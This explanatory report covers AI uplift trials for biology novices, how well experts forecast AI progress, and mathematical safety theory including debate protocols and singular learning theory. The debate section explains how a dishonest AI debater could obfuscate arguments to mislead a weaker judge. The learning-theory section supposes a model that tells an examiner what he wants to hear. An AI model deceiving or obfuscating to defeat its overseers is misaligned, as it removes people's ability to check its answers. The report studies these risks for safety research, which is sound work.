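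Another analysis combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in their difficulty and in people's skill. It estimated that a novice with AI would be 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without it. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after low completion rates had weakened their planned one, so it deserves less trust than the primary endpoint, even though it uses more of the data. Like them, I take the two results together to mean that mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little.

 

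Over the eight weeks, participants with AI models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without them became more certain that they were missing something. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, possibly because watching someone handle cells teaches a beginner more than reading about it.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

So few people finished that two more in the AI group would have reversed the main result, putting that group ahead 7.8% to 6.6%.

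*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, so they needed about 75 people in each group. Molecular cloning and virus production were much harder for novices than pilot tests and expert advice had suggested.

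The actual success rate gives a better idea of what the trial could detect. Suppose that 6.6% of people succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it, and that each group has 77 people. The difference between the groups will vary by chance from one trial to the next, with a standard error of

√[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 77] ≈ 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points.

In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true difference must be another 0.842 standard errors higher. The total is 2.49 standard errors, or about 13.4 points (2.49 × 5.4). The trial could therefore reliably detect a rise from 6.6% to about 20%, a tripling of the success rate. The exact test the team used for such small numbers is slightly less sensitive than this approximation.

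If AI really makes novices 1.42 times as likely to complete the core tasks (the unrounded figure from the combined analysis), it would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 9.4%. By the same method, the trial had only a 16% chance of detecting an improvement of that size. For an 80% chance, it would have needed about 1,200 people in each group.

A non-significant result was therefore likely whether the models did nothing or helped modestly. The confidence interval for the primary endpoint is more informative. It ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, so the results are compatible with a large reduction, no change or a doubling. They are hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase, in which about a third of the AI group would have completed all three tasks. This is good reason to lower estimates of the chance that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into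 competent virologists, but not of the chance that they have a modest effect.

### Smaller studies and easier tasks

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with only ten participants at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The participants, employees with no laboratory experience, attempted a routine three-day task with bacteria. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

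If AI had made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, at least three of those four would have been in the AI group 26% of the time by chance. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three for the other group but describes only two successes. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which probably reduced the difference between the groups.

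Romero-Severson and colleagues knew the study was too small for a significance test, and they doubt such tests suit uplift studies at all, because people vary so much and success is hard to measure. They would rather watch people work and record where AI helps and where it fails. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could use video kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Observation can reveal faults that don't show up in a success rate, but a government can't use it to determine whether uplift is 1.2-fold or tenfold.

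They also recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because uplift is hard to detect if most of the comparison group succeeds. This works if the effect is large, but an extremely hard task obscures a modest effect, as happened in the Active Site trial. Had half of the internet group succeeded, 77 people per group would have given about 83% power to detect a 1.4-fold increase. A future trial could include tasks of several difficulties and pre-register a measure of how far people get.

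### Novices at a computer

Researchers at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio found that AI helped novices much more when the tasks were done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices questions and computer-based problems from eight benchmarks. They report that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

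The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 is probably one too. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, still a large improvement at roughly three and a half times. On a test about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while expert virologists scored 22%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks in the study.

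The commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes both this study and Active Site's as randomised trials, but only part of this one was randomised. The ten participants who answered the written questions switched between working with and without AI in a fixed order. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability, but the participants could predict which condition came next. The other 47 each worked in a single condition, usually on one long task.

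The table sets the four studies side by side.

| Study | Participants | Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | One laboratory task, first attempt | 60% | 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology on a computer | Over 17% | About 5% |
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 people | Identifying a medical condition | Under 34.5% | At least as high |

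The UK's AISI also reported in December 2025 that leading models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Hong and colleagues list AISI's hands-on laboratory work among earlier studies that were small or short, so it isn't enough to determine how much models help novices in the lab.

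### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is what participants had to hand in. A novice answering a written question can submit the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from the AI group often contained text written by a model, and that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. In a laboratory, a novice has to carry out the steps physically, and may lose days before discovering that one was wrong.

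AI may also give novices less of an advantage when the comparison group already has the right sources. In one of Zhang's tasks, a long virology problem, the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper. People with AI then scored 53% and people without it 58%. The researchers suspect that the paper removed most of the advantage, because AI would mainly have helped by finding and summarising such a source. The result is hard to interpret, since they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

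People also differ in how well they use the models. In Bean's trial and on most of Zhang's tests, models did better alone than with a human user. At Active Site, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, records that most specialists interviewed about uplift studies wanted participants to have AI training or experience if the aim was to measure the most a model could do. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training before assigning the groups. Among those with AI, however, heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more prompting might not have helped.

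Bad advice may be a bigger part of the explanation. Joe Torres, a senior author of the Active Site trial, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND checked this against participants' conversations and notebooks.

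They concentrated on the choice of materials to combine in molecular cloning, which people make at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to have failed for lack of practical skill. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 people made their last attempt with suitable materials and a suitable method. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%).

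The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the other participants might not have reached 41% even with perfect advice. Still, the reanalysis weakens the view that tacit knowledge was the only obstacle. This matters for forecasting, because a better model can correct bad advice more easily than it can teach manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. Their study tested the advice but not whether a novice could carry it out.

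### Novices or experts

Some critics think these trials are wrong to study novices. A novice needs a great deal of help to become dangerous, whereas a trained biologist may lack only one or two skills. If AI can supply those skills before it can make a novice dangerous, a trial with novices will reveal the risk too late. Experts can also ask better questions and notice when an answer is wrong. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

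There is some evidence that experts gain more. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written tasks. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a test of 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, although even the best plan was not fully workable. Both tests, like Zhang's, assessed written answers, so they may overstate how much AI would help in a laboratory.

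The main argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt something harmful, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and ten experts attempt it, each with a 10% chance. Each group would average one success. If AI triples the novices' chances and raises the experts' by half, it adds two successes among the novices and half a success among the experts. With only 100 novices, it would add 0.2 among them, and the experts would matter more. Nobody knows how many novices or experts would try, and an expert's success might also do more damage.

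Trials with experts are much harder to run. Luca Righetti, another senior author of the Active Site trial, discusses the obstacles in an account published by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and work with potentially harmful uses needs stricter oversight.

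The choice of task also raises an ethical problem. Harmless routine work is difficult enough to test a beginner, but an expert would finish it without help. A task hard enough to show uplift among virologists might come uncomfortably close to the work the trial is meant to prevent, and participants would leave with new skills. A sensible next step would be to recruit biologists with laboratory training but no virology experience, and give them harmless tasks from outside their field. Active Site has suggested extending its method to doctoral students.

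### Cost and timing

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. METR compares this with $2.9 million for the written benchmark LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the virology troubleshooting test. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but the best models now outscore experts on most biology benchmarks, so a company can no longer learn much about risk from a high score.

Righetti thinks a shortage of capable staff is a greater obstacle than a lack of money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, designing and piloting tasks, obtaining ethical approval and recruiting participants. He expects later trials to be quicker. Most of the costs are fixed, so letting participants use one more model adds little to them. Measuring that model's effect separately would require another group of participants, and the power calculation shows how large that group might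 have to be.

AI companies usually plan to release a model a few days to a few weeks after training ends, which is too soon for an eight-week trial. Four new leading models came out during the Active Site trial. Its participants got GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, too late for either to affect much of their work. The paper appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session. As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, though Active Site intends to repeat its study.

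Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to check individual models between trials. Each trial would show how far the benchmark scores could be trusted. He also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since recent filters for dangerous requests probably took months to build.

The plan depends on the company being able to act on a result that arrives after release. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can tighten the safeguards when a trial finds more uplift than expected. But it can't take back copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

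## How well experts predict what AI will do

A company that releases a model months before anyone can finish a trial of it has to rely on predictions, usually from specialists. Specialists' estimates also supply most of the numbers in a threat model. But knowing a subject and predicting events in it are different skills. Virologists can explain why a cell culture died, but they have mostly seen this happen with graduate students' cultures, not those of people with no training. They also rarely state probabilities that anyone later checks.

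### Scoring a forecast

To find out who predicts well, researchers collect forecasts before anyone knows the result and score them afterwards. For yes-or-no questions they often use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

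The Brier score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an event has a 30% chance. If she says 30%, her expected score is

0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

If she plays safe and says 50%, it is 0.25, and if she rounds her answer down to zero, it is 0.30.

For a quantity, such as the success rate in a trial, forecasters give a range. One common scoring rule favors narrow ranges but heavily penalizes those that miss the result. Suppose Ann is 95% sure that the rate will be below 30%, and Ben is 95% sure that it will be below 60%. Each loses 5% of the gap between their figure and the result if the result is lower, and 95% of the gap if it is higher. If the rate turns out to be 5%, Ann loses 1.25 points and Ben loses 2.75. If it is 50%, Ann loses 19 points and Ben loses 0.5.

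*Superforecasters* are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the top 2% of forecasters in that project, most of whom stayed in the top 2% from year to year. The best forecasters thought more open-mindedly and spent longer deliberating and revising their answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, the median superforecaster answer scored 0.111 and the median public answer 0.145 (lower is better). It also describes an AI system that did about as well as the superforecasters.

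*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) reviewed the studies and found strong evidence that superforecasters beat the public and simple models, but little robust evidence that they beat domain experts.

### Predicting the laboratory trial

The Active Site trial made it possible to compare them. Before its results were available, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column below shows the figure with AI divided by the figure without it.

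| | Internet only | AI and internet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups' predictions were too high, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off.

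However, the virologists' main mistake was overestimating novices rather than misjudging AI. They expected 30% to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual rate. Perhaps people who do a procedure every week forget how much of it they had to learn. The trial's organisers had also planned for far more successes than they got. The ratio of the virologists' two median forecasts was closer to the result than the superforecasters' ratio, though individual virologists may have expected a different ratio.

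None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The virologists and everyone else came closest to significance in their forecasts of the AI group's success rate, with medians of 40% and 20% (P = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues compared superforecasters with all the experts, the P values were 0.24 for the AI group and 0.73 for the internet group. These tests compare means, so a few extreme guesses can obscure a difference between medians.

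Parry and colleagues also repeatedly drew new samples from their respondents to see how much the medians depended on who happened to take part. The order of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of these samples. They call the order robust, but it changed in up to a quarter of the samples, which leaves considerable doubt.

One result hints more strongly that the virologists did worse. Parry and colleagues ranked all 77 participants on 12 questions with known answers, and the top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If the groups were equally good, the top 15 would include no virologists by chance only about 1.5% of the time. But the cut-off at 15 was arbitrary, and striking patterns are easy to find if you look for them after the results are in.

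### Changing an estimate after the result

The same people estimated the probability that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. "Major" meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

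A small change was reasonable because the trial could not rule out that AI helped novices modestly, and novices' laboratory skill is only one factor in the risk of an outbreak. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. So a fivefold increase in novices' success rate would roughly double the estimated risk.

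The forecasters agreed with each other much more in the second survey. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial's result and to the forecasters seeing one another's forecasts, but the survey can't separate the two effects. People who see each other's answers can also converge on a wrong one.

Experts' forecasts may also agree more closely than the evidence justifies. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, the median forecast of the AI group's success rate was 7%, and the middle half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. With 77 people in that group, the only result in this range is five successes. Even if the true rate were 7%, the group would have exactly five successes only about 18% of the time.

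Researchers won't soon be able to tell which estimates of outbreak risk were right. If the annual risk is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without an outbreak is 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%, so ten years without an outbreak would barely help distinguish the two estimates. Trial results are useful partly because researchers can score forecasts of them within months.

### When experts expected too little

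On benchmarks, experts have tended to make the opposite mistake, expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. Most said after 2030. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

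The experts in that survey had put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached this level on the test. But when the institute surveyed people about the Active Site trial, after o3 had reached that level, the median estimate was again 0.3%. The samples differed, and some respondents may not have known about o3's score. Still, a company shouldn't assume that experts will raise their estimates as much as they said they would.

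In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts how well the best AI model would do on a very hard coding benchmark. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was probably "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader objected that the benchmark score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while four earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. This is a good reason to doubt that the jump was as large as it looked, but GPT-5.2 still reached the panel's 2030 forecast about five years early.

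Superforecasters did even worse than domain experts at predicting AI progress in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the forecasts for four AI milestones, including gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. On average, domain experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

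Both groups expected too much progress in green technology, where superforecasters were closer. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps superforecasters expect less change than experts do, which would make them more accurate only when progress is slow. That would also explain why they came closest on the Active Site trial.

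The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions that the institute could score. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

Forecasters can learn from their mistakes, though perhaps not equally fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated benchmark scores. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters still guessed too low. More recently, superforecasters have sometimes predicted faster progress than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their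 AI Timelines*, the superforecasters' median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, while the experts' was 2030.

### How both errors can be true

Experts can underestimate how well AI models will score on tests and overestimate what people will do with them, because a model's test score doesn't measure how well a person will do with its help. Suppose a novice finishes a procedure only if the model gives good advice, he follows it correctly and his hands are steady enough. The table gives an invented probability for each of these conditions.

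| | Good advice | Follows it | Manual skill | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 22.5% |
| Reality | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.4% |

The forecaster thought the model was much worse than it was, yet still predicted four times as many successes as there were. If he then read that the model had scored 90% on a test of advice, he might raise his forecast to about 40%, making it even less accurate.

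In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or banned AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced developers. Machine-learning experts had predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 38%, and economists had predicted 39%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. AI tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may well have disappeared, but the study shows that even people who have just used a tool can misjudge whether it helped.

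The gap may also shrink. Righetti points out in METR's account of the Active Site trial that people can take a long time to learn to use a model well, and that other developers may need months to build tools around it. A trial could therefore underestimate what the same model will eventually let people do. Forecasters surprised by one low result might overcorrect and set their next forecast too low.

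### Dividing the work

Specialists should identify the steps that matter, and practised forecasters should help estimate their probabilities. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such steps. They asked experts to diagram events that would change the probability of a distant outcome. In the laboratory case, a biologist might suggest asking whether novices can choose the right materials for molecular cloning. A forecaster might never think of that question, but once given it, can look for evidence on how often novices make such choices correctly.

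In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) used case studies and interviews with specialists to split one scenario into six quantities and estimate each. Six subject experts and five superforecasters then gave their own estimates. The two groups had similar medians, but individuals disagreed so much that some of their 90% ranges did not overlap. Uncertainty also grew along the chain of estimates, from about a factor of ten for the number of people who might be involved to about a factor of a thousand for the expected deaths.

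A median forecast doesn't show how uncertain each expert is or how much the experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper on the institute's standing panel, about half of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Reports should show both, because ten people who each say "somewhere between 1% and 50%" hold different views from a group in which five are sure of 1% and five are sure of 50%.

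They should also state exactly what the experts answered. The institute once asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually say that a given scenario best matched reality, then reported the answers as if they were the scenario's probability. It corrected the wording after critics complained, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. If the average panellist expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid progress", that doesn't mean anyone gives rapid progress a 23% chance.

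Researchers should record forecasts before the results are known, as Active Site did. Otherwise people who expected a large effect can easily persuade themselves afterwards that they expected a small one. The record also lets researchers identify which individuals forecast accurately, whatever their profession.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) favors superforecasters' estimates of catastrophic risks over those of domain experts. The superforecasters it discusses gave much lower estimates than most of the experts, but the paper acknowledges that there is little evidence about which group is more accurate. Accuracy on short-term questions may not show whose estimates of long-term risk are better. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well people predicted events in the next few years and how dangerous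 they thought the century would be.

The Active Site comparison is also too weak to justify setting experts aside. It included only 17 virologists and one trial, and it compared people chosen for their forecasting records with people chosen for their jobs. A fairer test would first give the virologists practice at estimating probabilities, and would include some who regularly teach beginners. Active Site's planned repeat of its trial would be a good opportunity for such a test.

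## What mathematicians contribute to safety theory

Nobody can safely run an experiment to find out how an AI system far more capable than its makers would behave. Some mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists therefore try to prove in advance what such a system will do, or how people could catch it misbehaving. A theorem applies only where its assumptions hold, so most disputes in this field are about assumptions.

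The wish for proofs comes partly from cryptography, where researchers have learned to distrust a defence if nobody can explain why it should work. *A perspective on AI safety* points out that defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) can look convincing until a new attacker breaks them. It recommends methods with explicit guarantees but notes that they are hard to scale to modern models.

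### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving and Askell's debate games with human players grew out of a mathematical argument in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In the paper's proposal, two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a judge rewards only the one that said the most useful true thing. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

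One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating before a judge who can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to count. There are 25 primes up to 100, but Alice says there are 26. Asked to split her total, she says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. The first figure is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice then claims six primes from 51 to 75, which is true, and five from 76 to 100, where there are only four. Each split leaves her defending a false figure for a shorter range, until she has to claim that a particular number, say 99, is prime. The judge can see that it isn't by dividing it by 3, so Bob wins.

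Narrowing 100 numbers down to one takes about seven splits, and narrowing down a billion takes only 30. The judge can therefore settle a question about a billion numbers by doing some addition and checking one of the numbers.

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require as they get larger, makes this precise. Suppose the judge is an algorithm *H* whose running time is *polynomial*, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. Working alone, it can solve the problems in a class called P. If one AI system may offer it an answer to check, it can solve those in a larger class, NP. In a debate, Alice wins if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge says yes:

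∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect play and a polynomial number of turns, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes many games in which finding the best move requires looking far ahead. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved this.

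The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues called it only an analogy for real AI systems. In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when competing agents chose the pixels. But the agents could only reveal real pixels, whereas a debater using words can make things up.

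### Making honesty affordable

Bob could refute Alice because he knew the right count for every range. If the question were about all the primes with up to 300 digits, no computer could count them, so an honest debater could not do his part. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Their rules also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, which the original method for checking a long simulation did not.

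In exchange, the honest side must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. For a large computer program, that would mean documenting why every part works. The rules also cover fewer problems than the original debate did.

Debates that narrow down to one disputed part avoid all this writing but have another weakness. Suppose Bob knows from a reliable source that Alice's total for the first billion numbers is wrong, but he can't count any part of the range himself. At each split he has to guess which half contains the error. His chance of guessing right 30 times in a row is about one in a billion. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can cause it deliberately by dividing an easy question into parts too hard for anyone, including herself, to answer. It also arose unprompted in earlier experiments.

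*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of obfuscated arguments by giving the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then has to choose one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

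Suppose Alice claims that a program works because each of its ten parts works. One part has a bug, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives every part a 90% chance of working. Any part Alice picks has a 90% chance of working, as Bob estimated, so on average she can't show that he is wrong, and he wins. If the program has no bugs and Alice can demonstrate this, 90% is too low for every part, and she can win by picking any of them.

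Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover wins against any estimator, but only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. To see why stability matters, suppose Alice has a correct argument with 1,000 steps, all of which must hold. Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance, which is so close to 100% that Alice can hardly show it is too low. Yet if the steps could fail independently, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so Alice would lose despite being right. She would do better with a more redundant argument, such as many overlapping tests that all suggest the program works.

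The rules therefore reject some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. This tradeoff is right for safety, but developers may not want to train models with rules that reject too many useful answers.

| Rules | What the honest side needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Unlimited computing power | Honest debaters may be unable to find a hidden flaw |
| Doubly-efficient debate | A polynomial number of steps | Someone must write out the full argument |
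| Prover-estimator debate | About as much computing power as the opponent | A true claim needs a stable argument |

The first public version of the prover-estimator proof mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that a part is true given what is known about other parts) instead of the chance that each part is true on its own. Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of UT Austin found and corrected the error, and are now co-authors. This is an unusually clear case of specialists improving safety research, because anyone with the right training can check the correction.

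Critics of debate can accept all these theorems and still doubt that the judge is reliable. The theorems assume that people answer small questions correctly. But the layperson who judged one of Irving and Askell's games picked the liar, and even psychiatrists can disagree about what a good reply is. When they do, a debate can't uncover a right answer that they would all accept.

Irving and colleagues had already said that only extensive testing could show whether debate works with people. Stability is also a partial answer, since it rules out arguments that depend on very precise human judgements. Experiments in which language models are both the debaters and the judge have shown some improvement in accuracy on standard sets of questions, but they can't show how well people would judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) takes another approach, dropping the second debater and studying rules under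 which a judge questions a single AI system.

### The shape of a network's error

The debate theorems do not depend on how the AI systems work inside, but singular learning theory, developed by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is about how a model's inner workings form as it learns. Training a neural network adjusts a large set of numbers, its *parameters*, to reduce its error. The error can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of the parameters. According to the podcast Manifold, Jesse Hoogland, co-founder of the research organisation Timaeus, hopes to use the shape of the valleys to learn about a model's internal structure and to build tools for testing and aligning it.

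The theory's central quantity is the *learning coefficient*, written λ. Take a point at the bottom of a valley, and consider all the nearby settings whose error is within a small amount ε of the lowest. Call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, so does the volume, roughly according to

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

where *c* is a constant. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings are almost as good as the best one.

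With only one parameter, *w*, the volume is just a length. If the error is w², it is below ε when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε. The length of this interval is 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. The second valley has a much flatter bottom:

| Permitted error ε | Length if error is w² | Length if error is w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
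| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

When the permitted error falls a hundredfold, the first interval becomes ten times shorter and the second only about three times shorter.

With two parameters, *a* and *b*, and an error of a² + b², the good settings form a disc with an area of πε, so λ is 1. In general, λ is half the number of parameters if each one matters separately, but in neural networks they often don't. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, when the correct output is always zero. Its error is proportional to a²b², so it is perfect whenever either parameter is zero. Its λ is 1/2, the same as for a single parameter with error w². The lines of perfect settings cross where both parameters are zero, and at such a point, called a singularity, the usual statistical approximations fail.

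Watanabe proved that λ governs how well a model generalises to new data under *Bayesian learning*, an idealised method that weighs every parameter setting by how well it explains the data. With *n* training examples, the expected extra error on new data is about λ/n, so halving λ helps as much as doubling the data. Edmund Lau, a researcher at AISI, has connected λ to the length of the shortest useful description of a model's parameters. A setting in a flat valley can be described well enough with fewer decimal places.

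This could matter for safety when two solutions fit the training data equally well. Suppose one has a coefficient λ of 10 and the other 11. Bayesian learning then favours the first by a factor of about *n*, the number of training examples, so with a million examples the odds are about a million to one. One solution might be to tell the truth and the other to tell the examiner what he wants to hear. If the examiner made no mistakes, both would fit the training data equally well, but their coefficients might still differ. Nothing in the theory guarantees that the honest solution has the smaller coefficient.

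Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a large network, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. A program starts from the trained parameters, takes many small random steps with a pull towards lower error, and records how far the error rises on average. In the one-parameter examples, the average rise in suitable units equals λ exactly, which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

In a talk summarised in the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, Ronan Hitchcock said there was evidence that such samplers could measure the local geometry of very large networks. He said theorists poorly understood why this worked and found it surprising in several respects. At the same event, Chris Elliott presented experiments that supported using the coefficient for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

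The main objection is that the theorems describe Bayesian learning with ever more data, whereas engineers train networks for a limited time by repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss. Hitchcock's talk addressed the question "Is training Bayesian learning?", which is still open. In his own talk, Simon Pepin Lehalleur pointed out that the theory also does not by itself explain how the steps of a computation are reflected in the shape of the loss landscape.

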